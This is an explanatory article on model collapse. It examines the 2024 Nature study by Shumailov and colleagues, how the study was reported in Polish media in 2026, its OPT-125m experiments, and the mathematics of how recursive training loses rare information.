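# The Oxford-led finding that language models degrade when trained on their own output

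## The July 2026 report and the study behind it

Model collapse is the degradation of successive AI models when each one learns from data that earlier ones produced. The concern is mostly about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous quantities of text. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of that text, but language models now write a growing part of what appears online. Developers may therefore collect machine-written text to train their next models, and each model may be slightly worse than the last. A group led from the University of Oxford published the best-known study of the effect in *Nature* in July 2024.

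Two years later the finding was in the news again in Poland. By 5 July 2026 a story from the portal Wirtualna Polska had reached Wykop, a site where users post links and vote on them. The entry was headlined *AI uczona na własnych tekstach traci kontakt z rzeczywistością. Badacze z Oxford* (roughly, "AI taught on its own texts loses contact with reality. Researchers from Oxford"). According to its summary, language models trained on their own output begin to misperceive reality and lose the capacity for unusual ideas, and without a supply of human creative work they will grow poorer. The most popular of the 55 comments was a sarcastic "you don't say". Another user attached a link headed "untrue information".

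The summary gives no title, author or journal, and there is no sign of a new Oxford study on the subject in 2026. The summary's wording points to the 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which defines model collapse as a process in which models train on polluted data and "then mis-perceive reality". The Polish phrase *błędnie postrzegać rzeczywistość* is almost a literal translation. The headline resembles a remark by co-author Yarin Gal that the more models feed on their own output, "the further they drift from reality". The remark appears in the University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, *New research warns of potential ‘collapse’ of machine learning models*.

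Other coverage from 2026 fits the same reading. A Techopedia article traces the idea of models "drifting away from reality" to the 2024 paper, and a later Wykop entry, *Czy internet zalany treściami AI zacznie niszczyć samą sztuczną inteligencję?*, credits a similar claim to research in *Nature*. New work on model collapse did make news that spring, but *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (King's College London, 2026) describes research from London on preventing the problem. The link between the July story and the 2024 paper is still an inference, but a fairly safe one.

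### The paper and its authors

The work first appeared in 2023 as a preprint, a paper released before peer review. The team introduced it on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. They first called the effect "model dementia", but dropped the name when a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected. They then asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for a new title and chose *The Curse of Recursion* from its five suggestions. The term "model collapse" was already in the 2023 post, so the King's College announcement is wrong to date it to 2024.

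*Nature* received the manuscript on 20 October 2023, accepted it on 14 May 2024 and published it online on 24 July. Of the six authors, two were at Oxford: Ilia Shumailov, who did the work as a junior research fellow at Christ Church, and Gal, who headed the research group. Zakhar Shumaylov was at Cambridge, Yiren Zhao at Imperial College London, and Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Ross Anderson, of Cambridge and Edinburgh, died before publication, and the others dedicated the paper to him. According to the paper's contribution statement, Shumailov and Shumaylov proposed the idea and led the research together, while Shumailov and Zhao built the experiments on language models. "Oxford-led" is therefore a fair description, though most of the six worked elsewhere. In March 2025, *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed one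 symbol in the theory section and left the findings unchanged.

### The terms

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "she poured the tea into the", the token "cup" might get a probability of 0.6, "pot" 0.1 and "violin" one in a million. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one and form a probability distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage, so a language model also defines a distribution over texts.

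Training sets these probabilities. A training program gradually adjusts the model's many internal values, called parameters, so that the tokens that really came next in the training text become more probable. The result is an estimate of the distribution from which the text came. Developers usually train a model first on a huge general collection of text (pre-training) and then, for a shorter time, on a smaller one (fine-tuning). The language-model experiments in the *Nature* paper all used fine-tuning, on OPT-125m, a Meta model with about 125 million parameters, which was small even in 2024.

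The tail of a distribution is its low-probability part. In human writing, the tail holds uncommon surnames, obscure facts, minority dialects and odd turns of phrase, which are individually rare but together make up a good deal of what people write. A finite sample easily misses any one of them. For example, an expression that occurs once in a million sentences will probably be absent from a sample of a hundred thousand. Shumailov and colleagues say this matters because low-probability events often concern marginalised groups, so a model that loses them treats those groups less fairly, and because such events are vital for understanding complex systems.

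A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into text. The simplest rule is to draw each token at random in proportion to its probability. If the model gives a rare word a 1% chance at a certain point, random drawing will produce it about once in a hundred tries, while a rule that always takes the most likely token will never produce it. The *Nature* paper used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations (five, in this case) and favours those with the highest overall probability, so it also tends to leave out unlikely words. This matters for collapse because the next model trains only on the text that decoding produces, so it never sees a rare word that the first model learned but decoding left out.

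Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. If the model assigned probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N to the text's N tokens, the perplexity is the product of those probabilities raised to the power −1/N. For example, if a model gave the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16, and 1/16 to the power −1/2 is 4. On average, the model predicted the text as well as if it had faced four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity on human text measures how closely a model still matches human writing, not whether its statements are true.

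Synthetic data is training data that a model produced. Human data is text that people wrote, and in this research it stands for the original distribution, which the models are supposed to learn. A generation is one round of training a model and using it to produce the next model's training data.

### What the definition covers

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early model collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. It can still write fluent and mostly correct text, so someone who asks only common questions might notice nothing. In late model collapse, the model settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety. This stage produces the repetition and nonsense that headlines describe.

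In an interview with Bresge (2023), in *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to 'model collapse,' researchers warn*, Papernot compared training models on their own output to photocopying a photocopy, where each round adds artefacts until most of the original page is gone. That comparison suits the build-up of errors. The 2023 blog post has a better one for the loss of range, in which a music model trained on Mozart produces something like Mozart without the sparkle. Its authors call this "Salieri", and Salieri is then used to train the next model.

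"Reality" in the definition is a loose word for the original distribution. The language models in these experiments had contact with the world only through text, and the researchers compared their output with other text, not with facts. A slightly odd consequence is that a model that repeats a common false belief as often as people do has, by this definition, lost nothing, while a model that drops a rare but true statement has begun to collapse. The Polish summary is similarly loose in describing the loss of the distribution's tail as a loss of "unusual ideas." The tail probably contains many unusual ideas, but it also contains typing errors, and the researchers did not test any model for originality.

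The definition also requires that a new model be trained. *RAG Collapse* (Smith, 2026) describes a feedback loop that runs through a search tool. An AI system looks up documents before it answers, some of those documents are its own earlier output, and it cites them more than their quality warrants. In Smith's simulations, 79.6% of 1,528 runs ended with collapsed responses. Nobody retrained a model during those runs, so this is a related problem with a similar name. Smith summarises the *Nature* paper well in one sentence, saying that responses become less diverse and eventually stop resembling the original training data.

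### How the claim changed in the press

Some of the exaggeration came from the researchers and their university. The researchers' blog post said that text "becomes garbage" within a few generations and that people were about to "fill the Internet with blah". Oxford's announcement said the study had found that hardware was improving while data was not, although the paper did not measure how the quality of available data had changed. On the day the paper was published, Christ Church, Oxford, published *Could machine learning models cause their own collapse?*, which named ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples of the systems at risk, though the researchers had tested neither.

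News outlets went further. Gizmodo reported that AI models "can recursively destroy themselves", then a few paragraphs later gave Shumailov's narrower wording, in which models break down because of "indiscriminate training on synthetic data". According to Live Science's *AI models trained on 'synthetic data' could break down*, the result could be an internet full of unintelligible gibberish. This nearly reverses the paper, which is about what machine-written text on the web may do to models. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* reported that the researchers considered eventual collapse inevitable for large models trained on their own data. The researchers do use the word "inevitable", but their proofs are about simple mathematical models, mostly over an unlimited number of generations. They write that complete collapse "may or may not occur" in actual experiments.

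The Polish coverage of 2026 also presented a finding about what would happen under certain conditions as something already happening. Two weeks before the Wykop entry, the journalist Katarzyna Kucharczyk opened her Rzeczpospolita article *AI staje się coraz głupsza?* (2026) ("Is AI getting ever dumber?") with the news that scientists from Oxford and Cambridge were sounding the alarm because the quality of AI answers is falling. If these scientists were Shumailov and colleagues, as the pairing of universities suggests, their work cannot support that claim. They compared generations of one small model under laboratory conditions and never measured a deployed chatbot.

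Several of the experts Kucharczyk quoted made the same point. Patryk Oleszczuk of the software firm SaldeoSMART thought it was hard to speak of AI becoming dumber in general. Michał Grega, head of the company Aiseemo, accurately described the theory, including the early loss of rare cases. Marek Jeleśniański, an analyst of language models, found it difficult to call current models worse than earlier ones, though he acknowledged that they sometimes regress in particular areas. Jacek Gralak of Transition Technologies PSC complained that laypeople and parties with an interest in the dispute, including suppliers of traditional IT systems, misread such studies.

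Five days later, Petryszyn (2026) retold the story on a gaming site with little of this caution. *Modele AI karmione treściami AI. Eksperci ostrzegają przed kanibalizacją* called the phenomenon "cannibalisation" and "Habsburg AI", after the dynasty known for marrying within the family. In this version, Kucharczyk's estimate for English-language articles became one for the English-language internet. In November, Rzeczpospolita itself published an article with nearly the opposite message. Under a headline saying that AI is not getting dumber at all, *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026) suggested that users were complaining because they had become more demanding.

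### The warning as an argument

Bad headlines do not make the underlying worry wrong. Stated carefully, it is an argument with five premises:

1. A model's output carries less information about the original distribution than the data on which the model trained.
2. A successor that trains on this output inherits the loss and adds to it.
3. Successors train on such output in place of human data.
4. The output goes into training unselected.
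5. The web is filling with model output, and developers take it in when they gather training data.

Therefore future models will degrade.

The *Nature* paper argues directly for the two claims about loss. Shumailov and colleagues trace the loss to three sources of error. The main one is that a finite sample can miss parts of the true distribution. The other two are that a model may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and that training may not find the best model available. These errors compound from one generation to the next. The researchers note that the errors can sometimes offset each other, so a more flexible model may either correct the noise in its data or amplify it.

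The theory in the *Nature* paper assumes replacement, meaning that each generation's synthetic data displaces all earlier data. The researchers describe each new dataset as a mixture of text from the newest model, data from the previous generation, and original human data, and for their proofs they set the last two shares to zero. The printed version set the wrong share to zero, which they corrected in 2025. The alternative to replacement is accumulation, in which developers add synthetic data to the human data and keep everything. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a later paper, objects that the early studies largely assumed replacement, although accumulation is arguably more realistic. The *Nature* paper offers some evidence that the choice matters. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed a tenth of the human data back in at each generation, and the damage was only minor.

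The paper's abstract limits its warning to "indiscriminate" use of model output. Developers can instead filter the output with a test that brings in information from outside the model, such as a human judge or a program that checks mathematical proofs. The warning applies when this verification is absent or too weak to help. Scimex kept this condition in its summary of the study for journalists, *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*: training on AI-generated data is "not impossible", but developers must take filtering seriously.

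The authors claim that if most future models also train on text scraped from the web, they will inevitably train on text written by earlier models. Experiments with small models cannot show how much of the web is machine-written or how much of that text ends up in training data. In 2023 Papernot thought that chatbots had enough human data to continue developing for the time being, but that developers would not be able to rely as heavily on web data for further growth.

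The conclusion is also ambiguous. "Degrade" can mean that a model trained on synthetic data is worse than the same model would have been with human data. The experiment made this comparison, changing only the data and keeping the model and method fixed. "Degrade" can also mean that next year's models will be worse than this year's, which is how most readers will take the headline. The five premises are not enough to support this second claim, because developers also make models larger and improve their methods. A new model could lose part of the tail to synthetic data and still outperform the one before it on almost everything people use it for. The paper closes with a more modest warning than either claim: unless developers keep access to human data and share information about where text comes from, it "may become increasingly difficult" to train newer models, and those who collected their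 data before machine-written text spread will have an advantage.

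## What the researchers tested and what they found

Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when a new model trains mostly on text from earlier models. They had a small language model produce a substitute for a collection of human text, trained a second model on that substitute, and repeated the process until nine models in a row had trained on generated text. They also ran similar experiments on two simpler types of model, one for clouds of points and one for images of handwritten digits.

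### How the experiment worked

The researchers started from Meta's pre-trained OPT-125m. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so most people who need one for a particular purpose fine-tune a ready-made model. The researchers fine-tuned theirs to predict text from wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles often used to test language models. Training on these human-written articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to an average of 34, meaning it had become much better at predicting the text. This fine-tuned model is generation 0.

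To make training data for generation 1, the researchers cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, or very roughly 50 words. They gave generation 0 one block at a time and had it predict the next 64 tokens. The predictions formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained OPT-125m on this dataset to get generation 1, used generation 1 to produce the data for generation 2, and continued this way through generation 9. They ran the sequence five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training.

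The models produced their predictions by five-way beam search. The search starts with the five most probable next tokens and extends each one with every token that could follow it. It multiplies the probabilities along each extended sequence and keeps the five with the highest products. It repeats this until the sequences are 64 tokens long, then outputs the most probable one.

A smaller beam search, which keeps only two candidates at each step, shows the effect. Suppose the text so far is "the church has a", and the model gives "tall" a probability of 0.5, "square" 0.4 and "leaning" 0.1. The search keeps "tall" and "square". If the most likely word after "tall" is "spire", at 0.3, and the most likely after "square" is "tower", at 0.9, the search chooses "square tower", at 0.36, over "tall spire", at 0.15. It dropped "leaning" at the first step, whereas random sampling would have picked that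 word one time in ten.

The researchers say a model with zero error would reproduce wikitext2 exactly under this procedure, but that is true only of a model that could tell which words each Wikipedia author wrote next. A model that had learned the distribution of human text perfectly would still get many blocks wrong, because 64 tokens rarely determine what follows and beam search looks for the most likely continuation. Some of the loss in this experiment therefore comes from beam search and would occur even with such a model.

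The researchers ran the chain under two conditions. In one, each model trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and no model after generation 0 trained on any of the original articles. In the other, each model trained for ten epochs, and the researchers added back a random 10% of the original data at every generation. *Study Reveals Serious Defects in Models Trained on Their Own Content*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the resulting mixture as 90% generated and 10% original. Because the conditions differ in training time as well as data, comparing them cannot show exactly how much the original data helped.

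Even the condition without human training data still relied partly on human writing. Every generation started again from the pre-trained OPT-125m and, as the paper describes it, wrote its continuations from blocks of the original articles. The researchers also used human-written text held back for validation to pick the best-performing model as the base for later generations, and they note that collapse could therefore be more pronounced in practice.

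### How much worse the models became

Shumailov and colleagues report that without human data the models still learned the task but lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This range seems to be the size of the increase in perplexity. It cannot mean a rise from 20 to 28, because generation 0 already had a perplexity of 34 and the scale on the paper's graph runs from about 35 to 60. An increase of 20 to 28 points would put the later models at roughly 54 to 62, which fits the graph. *The Curse of Recursion*, the preprint by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), is a little clearer because it has a dash before the phrase where the *Nature* version has a comma. Shumailov and colleagues do not explain whether the range covers the five runs or different generations, and they did not change the phrase in their 2025 correction.

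A rise in perplexity from 34 to about 60 is a substantial deterioration, but OPT-125m scored 115 without fine-tuning. Models trained only on generated text therefore kept between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 81-point improvement from fine-tuning. Perplexity points somewhat overstate how much they kept, because training works with the logarithms of probabilities. On a logarithmic scale, they kept between a half and three-fifths of the improvement.

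The late models still predicted Wikipedia articles better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning, which suggests they had learned more than gibberish. The researchers conclude that models can learn some of the underlying task from generated data. Gizmodo's *AI Learning From Its Own Nonsense Might Just Self-Destruct, Experts Warn* said that models can turn original content into "irredeemable gibberish" over just a few generations. Some of the output did look like that, but the figures are hard to reconcile with such coverage.

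When the researchers kept a tenth of the human data, the degradation was minor. The graph for this condition runs only from about 32 to 42, so even the worst average perplexity was probably no higher than the low forties. In *Comments on Shumailov et al*, the machine-learning researcher Rylan Schaeffer points to this result because it means that a little real data lowered perplexity even in an experiment famous for showing collapse. The extra five epochs may account for some of the difference, but the result at least suggests that severe collapse depends on removing almost all the human data.

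### How the text changed

Perplexity on human text measures how well the later models predicted Wikipedia, but not what they generated. To study their output, the researchers measured the perplexity of each generation's sequences under generation 0, the model trained on human text. A higher perplexity means the sequences were less likely under that model.

The output changed in two directions at once. A growing share of it had very low perplexity, so generation 0 would have found it highly predictable. At the same time, later generations produced a long tail of text with very high perplexity, which the researchers describe as samples that the original model would never produce. ("Never" is a little strong, since a language model gives almost any text some small probability.)

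A model can become more repetitive overall while also writing some things that no earlier model would have written. It becomes more repetitive because each model trains on text generated by beam search, which is more predictable than human writing, and grows more confident in the same patterns. The new text appears because each model also makes some mistakes, and the next one learns them as if they were good text.

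This new tail differs from the tail of human writing. A rare surname in a Wikipedia article is improbable but real, whereas the researchers interpret the improbable sequences from later models as accumulated errors. The histograms are good evidence that the output moved away from the original distribution, but only indirect evidence about which rare cases were lost, because they do not track whether any particular rare word or fact survived. Shumailov and colleagues infer that, as predictable text piles up, the data will probably shrink towards a single repeated output, though the experiment stopped well before that point.

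The example most news stories repeated starts with a passage about parish church towers. According to the passage, one writer, Poyntz Wright, attributes the building work to a master mason and a small travelling team. Others think leading architects designed the towers, drawing on early examples of "Perpendicular", a late Gothic style. The passage ends on the word "Perpendicular", and each generation of the model had to continue from there.

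Generation 0, the model trained on human text, continued with "Revival architecture" and named a St John's Cathedral in London. It then described an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century. Its text was fluent and on topic but already contained factual errors. Generation 1 moved on to St Peter's Basilica, placed it in Rome or Buenos Aires, and discussed whether the buildings dated from the reign of Pope Innocent III.

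In the supplement, Shumailov and colleagues add the outputs of generations 3 and 7. Generation 3 assigned St Peter's to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints twice in a row, then repeated a nine-word phrase from generation 1, "There is no evidence that any of these buildings". Generation 5 turned "Perpendicular" into "Perpendicularism", which "had been translated into more than 100 languages", and listed 24 of them. Generation 7 began with "architecture in England" but soon became an interview with *The New York Times*, in which someone called Wright defends being able to do as one wants. By generation 9, the text had moved from architecture to the world's largest populations of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits, and it broke off at "yellow".

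The jackrabbit example is memorable but fairly weak evidence. It follows a single passage, and the researchers do not explain how they chose it or which of the two conditions produced it. The decline is also uneven, as generation 7 is closer to the subject than generation 5 for three words. But the example does illustrate both changes in the histograms. Generation 0 would probably have assigned a low probability to the jump from churches to jackrabbits, while a fifth tail colour is very easy to predict after four.

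Much of the output was repetitive, and the researchers wanted to rule out repetition as the cause of the collapse. They point out that nearly all text-generation models repeat themselves, including those never trained on synthetic data. The press summary on Scimex instead applies "nearly all" to the models in the experiment, which makes repetition look like a symptom specific to collapse.

To test the explanation, Shumailov and colleagues added a repetition penalty of 2.0, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty pushed the models toward less probable continuations, and models trained on the resulting text performed even worse. Perplexity doubled "compared with the original". If "the original" means generation 0, the figure would be about 68. If it means the same experiment without the penalty, the figure would be above 100, close to the level before any fine-tuning.

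Suppressing repetition did not prevent the damage, but the test cannot rule out repetition as a contributing cause, because the penalty distorts the text in its own way. It discourages all repeated tokens, including words such as "the" and "of" that human writers constantly reuse. This makes the text unlike ordinary English in a different way, which may explain part of the doubling. Replacing beam search with random sampling would have been a more useful check, since it would have shown how much of the collapse came from always searching for likely text, but the paper does not report this comparison.

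### The same process in simpler models

Shumailov and colleagues trained the simpler models from scratch at each generation, with no original data after the first. Collapse went furthest in these tests.

One experiment used a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a combination of several bell-shaped clouds. The researchers created two clouds of artificial points, fitted the model to them, drew a thousand new points from the fitted model and fitted the next model to those. The fit was very good at first. By generation 50 the model had the shape of the data wrong, and by generation 2,000 it had shrunk almost to a single point. When they repeated the process with samples of 500 to 200,000 points, the distance from the original model again grew over the generations. With the largest samples the distance sometimes jumped, which they attributed to the fitting algorithm's limited precision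 and the fixed number of steps they allowed it.

The other test used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. The researchers trained one on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then fed random lists of numbers to the decoder, trained a new autoencoder on the resulting images, and repeated the process. By generation 20, the images looked like a blend of all the digits, with no distinguishable classes. The researchers found the same degradation in several independent runs.

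The researchers also ran the later images through the original encoder, much as they had used generation 0 to score the later text. The encoder placed these images closer and closer to the centre of the range it had learned, where typical digits would be, even as they became harder for a person to recognise. Similarly, generation 0 assigned high probability to a growing share of the later language models' text. In both cases, a score from the original model can improve while the output gets worse.

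These tests make it more plausible that collapse is a general feature of training in a closed loop and not a quirk of OPT-125m. They are less informative about how badly a language model would degrade. Two clouds of points and ten digits are simple enough for a model to lose nearly everything, and with the point clouds this took up to 2,000 generations. The language models went through nine generations, and each started from a model already pre-trained on English text.

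### How far the results reach

In the 2023 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues were more cautious about language models than in the *Nature* paper. They wrote that "only early signs of model collapse can be detected" when models are fine-tuned instead of trained from scratch. The *Nature* paper omits that sentence, although the main figures for the language models are the same in both versions. The preprint's description seems to fit the perplexity results better. A model that still predicts human text much better than it did before fine-tuning has not lost all resemblance to the original distribution, although generation 9's output about jackrabbits may look like late collapse.

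In *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues claim that the effect would carry over to larger language models trained without fine-tuning, and write that they "can easily replicate" all of the paper's experiments with such models. They decided against doing so because, by a published estimate, training one moderately large model emits twice as much carbon dioxide as an American does in a lifetime. Even the small experiments took weeks to run. They also considered fine-tuning the more realistic setting for a proof of concept.

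The environmental reason for not training from scratch is understandable for a large model, but much weaker for one with 125 million parameters, which the researchers could have trained using far less energy. Without such a run, the claim about larger models is a prediction. The researchers' theory doesn't settle it either, and an experiment on one model size cannot show whether a larger model would lose less information, lose it more slowly, or learn its predecessor's errors more faithfully.

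Fine-tuning is a realistic setting for someone who adapts a small existing model with generated examples, but the paper's warning is mainly about future versions of GPT that learn from text scraped from the web, which developers use mostly in pre-training. A fine-tuned model retains some of what it learned from human text in pre-training. A model pre-trained largely on synthetic data would have learned much less from human text, so the experiment probably understates the danger in this respect.

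Other parts of the design probably overstate the degradation. Schaeffer, who co-wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objects that the researchers discarded all or 90% of the earlier data at every generation and kept the dataset the same size. Meta, by contrast, increased the training data for its Llama models from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. The researchers also added no new human-written text, while in reality people keep publishing text that developers can collect. Schaeffer's group found that collapse did not occur when they added synthetic data to the earlier data without replacing any of it.

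Schaeffer concludes that model collapse appears when researchers deliberately induce it under unrealistic conditions. That is a fair description of this experiment, but a weaker criticism than it sounds, because researchers often create extreme conditions to find out whether an effect exists. Shumailov and colleagues stated openly that text from earlier models forms most of the training data. The models did get worse under that condition, and others can check the result because the team released *Public code for Model Collapse* (2024) four months before the paper came out.

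The choice of beam search is harder to defend. The paper's theorems concern random samples, where rare cases disappear by chance. Beam search removes many of them by design, at every generation, whatever the size of the dataset. The language-model results therefore combine the loss the theory describes with a loss that a different decoding rule might have greatly reduced, and the paper does not separate the two.

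## Why repeated copying loses information, and how fast

Every model in a chain learns from an imperfect copy of the original distribution and adds more errors. In theory, if each model trains only on the previous one's output, the chain must eventually lose almost all information about the original distribution, but with large datasets this should take a very long time. In experiments, language models degrade much sooner. The difference seems to depend on whether the errors are random and partly cancel out, or push in the same direction at every generation.

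### Three sources of error

According to the *Nature* paper, the main source of error is *statistical approximation error*, which arises because a finite sample never matches a distribution exactly. In the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues estimated the centre of a bell curve from 10 million random numbers and got about 0.00025, when the true centre was zero. The next model in a chain would start from 0.00025 and add its own error.

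*Functional expressivity error* occurs when a model cannot represent the distribution, however much data it has. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting one bell curve to data that come from two. If the data were the lengths of two species of fish, one about 20 cm long and the other about 60 cm, the fitted curve might centre on 40 cm, a length that hardly any of the fish have. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the second model would be fitting a single bell curve to data from a single bell curve, which it can do perfectly.

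*Functional approximation error* comes from the learning procedure, which may not find the best model available. The preprint did not list it separately. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues analyse a method that describes a distribution as a sum of fixed patterns and penalises complicated descriptions. The penalty shrinks some patterns more than others at every generation, so the description relies on fewer and fewer of them, even with unlimited data. If each generation kept 90% of one pattern and 50% of another, five generations would leave about 59% of the first and 3% of the second.

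Most of the mathematics concerns finite samples, because sampling error is the easiest of the three types of error to calculate and can cause collapse on its own.

### How a rare word disappears

The simplest possible language model is a list of words with a probability for each, ignoring word order. Making the next model means drawing a fixed number of words at random according to those probabilities, then using each word's share of the sample as its new probability. This kind of model can represent any set of probabilities and learns its data perfectly, so sampling is the only source of error.

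Suppose a surname has a probability of 1/1000 and the sample contains 1,000 words. Each draw misses the surname with probability 0.999, so all 1,000 draws miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they all miss it, the next model gives the surname a probability of zero, and no later model will produce it unless someone adds outside data.

The surname also has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once and a 26% chance of appearing more than once, in which case the next model overestimates how common it is. These gains and losses balance on average, so the surname's expected probability stays at 1/1000. But only a drop to zero is permanent. Population geneticists use the same mathematics to describe genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants from a small population.

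Eventually, this removes every word but one. Whatever mixture of words the model has, the next sample could consist of a single word repeated 1,000 times. The chance of this may be extremely small, but it never falls below a fixed minimum, so such a sample is certain to occur over an unlimited number of generations. From then on, every model produces only that word. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state, because the process can enter it but not leave.

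Each word's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability. The surname's expected probability is 1/1000 at every generation, including the last, when its actual probability must be one or zero. The surname must therefore take over in one chain out of a thousand, on average, and disappear from the rest. Even "the", roughly one word in twenty of English text, would be the survivor in only about one chain in twenty. Shumailov and colleagues sketch this result, and *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves it for a simple model that predicts the next word from the words before it.

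Shumailov and colleagues extend the argument to computer models in general. A computer stores each parameter with limited precision, so a model has a finite number of possible states, and if some of these are absorbing, the chain should end up in one of them. This is correct if the model can represent a single repeated output and training can reach it, but the researchers acknowledge in the supplement that they cannot calculate the average time to collapse without knowing the fitting procedure.

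### How long the loss takes

For the simple word list, it is easier to work out how fast diversity is lost. One way to measure diversity is the probability that two words drawn at random from the model are different. Drawing two words from the model is equivalent to picking two entries at random from the M words it trained on. With probability 1/M, both draws pick the same entry, so the words match. Otherwise, they pick separate entries, which the previous model produced independently, so the words are as likely to differ as two words drawn from that model.

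Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/M at each generation, a formula that Seddik and colleagues also derive. When M is 1,000, each generation keeps 99.9% of the diversity. At that rate, diversity halves in about 693 generations, compared with about 693,000 when M is a million.

Seddik and colleagues also put limits on the expected time until only one word is left. This time is at least roughly proportional to the sample size and at most roughly proportional to its square. In their simulations, with samples of 10 to 400, the time was close to the lower limit. They found that a distribution that starts out less diverse collapses sooner.

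Rare words disappear much faster than these figures suggest. After ten generations with samples of 1,000, the model has lost only about 1% of its diversity by this measure, but the surname has probably disappeared. The measure depends mostly on common words because they make up most randomly drawn pairs.

According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), a word that occurs λ times in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ·g_k) of surviving k generations. Here g_k starts at 1 and shrinks with each generation according to g_k = 1 − exp(−g_(k−1)). After ten generations it is about 0.17, so a word that occurs once in the original data has about a 16% chance of lasting that long. The chance is at least 82% for a word that occurs ten times and more than 99% for one that occurs thirty times.

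The time a model takes to forget a word is therefore roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data. Suresh and colleagues compared their formula with models trained recursively on WikiText-2, the collection of Wikipedia articles used in the *Nature* experiment, with each generation producing a million tokens. The formula strictly applies only to single words, but it also closely matched the number of different word sequences that survived.

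In a large text, around half of the different words typically occur only once. Sampling error would remove about five-sixths of these within ten generations, even from an enormous text, because a word's chance of surviving depends on how many times it occurs. This explains early collapse fairly well. However, almost all everyday words would remain, and common words would keep nearly the same frequencies, so sampling error is a poor explanation for why a model would soon start to repeat itself.

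### The same loss with a bell curve

Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for Gaussian distributions, the bell curves that describe many kinds of measurement. A bell curve has a mean, which is its centre, and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In each generation, the new curve takes its mean and variance from a sample drawn from the previous curve.

Suppose adult heights have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, which makes the variance 100, and each generation draws 100 heights. The sample variance is typically about 14% too high or too low, but it is correct on average, so the expected variance stays at 100 in every generation. The errors multiply from one generation to the next, however, and a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 1.14 × 0.86, or 98%, of the original variance, a typical loss of about 1% per generation.

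After 100 generations, a typical chain has a variance of about 36, a little over a third of the original, and a standard deviation of about 6 cm. Roughly a quarter of chains end with more variance than they started with, and some have so much that the average over all chains is still 100, even though most have collapsed.

The mean also drifts. The expected squared difference between the mean of 100 heights and the centre of the curve is one hundredth of the variance, or 1 cm² in the first generation. Since the expected variance never changes, each generation adds another 1 cm² on average. After 100 generations, the expected squared shift is 100 cm², which equals the original variance. By then, the heights in a typical chain vary much less than real heights, and their average is wrong by several centimetres.

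According to the theorem, if the sample size stays fixed, the variance falls to zero with probability one, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Shumailov and colleagues explain this as the approximation moving "arbitrarily far" from the original, which is true of the average over many chains. Suresh and colleagues show that the mean of each chain settles at a finite value, because the steps get smaller as the variance shrinks. The average distance keeps growing because a few chains go extremely far.

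Larger samples slow the drift. In the supplement, Shumailov and colleagues find that the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of generations to keep the expected distance finite. If the heights sample grew from 100 to 400, 900, 1,600 and so on, the expected squared shift would never exceed about 1.6% of the original variance. With samples of 100, 200, 300 and so on, it would grow without limit, but would reach only about 5% after 100 generations.

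Suresh and colleagues prove that when the sample size is the same in every generation, the time to collapse is at most roughly proportional to that size. A typical chain takes about 450 generations to lose nine-tenths of its standard deviation with 100 samples per generation, and about 4.6 million generations with a million samples. They conclude that models should lose information slowly if training comes close to the best fit to the data, though they describe the distributions they studied as "almost toy-like".

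### Why experiments go wrong sooner

WikiText-2 contains roughly two million tokens. If the models in the *Nature* experiment had been simple word lists, they would have lost less than a thousandth of one percent of their diversity over nine generations of sampling. But the models' output was already full of repeated phrases by the ninth generation, so this kind of sampling error cannot be the whole explanation.

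One reason language models degrade quickly may be that they learn a separate next-token distribution for each context, meaning the text that comes before the token. The word "church" may appear thousands of times in a dataset, but "the church has a" may appear only twice. Seddik and colleagues point out that when there are many contexts, each has few examples, so collapse within a single context can be quick. With two examples per generation, expected diversity would halve each time, leaving about 0.2% after nine generations.

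However, their mathematical model learns each context separately, so its predictions after "the church has a" depend only on those two examples. A neural network can also learn from similar phrases, such as "the chapel has a", so it should lose information more slowly. The models in the *Nature* experiment also started each generation with what they had learned in pre-training.

The calculations also assume that each generation draws a fresh random sample, so a word that is too common in one generation is as likely to become less common as more common in the next. An error that favours the same words every time does not cancel out in this way, and more data does not remove it. At least two features of real experiments can cause such errors.

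### When every generation uses the same random numbers

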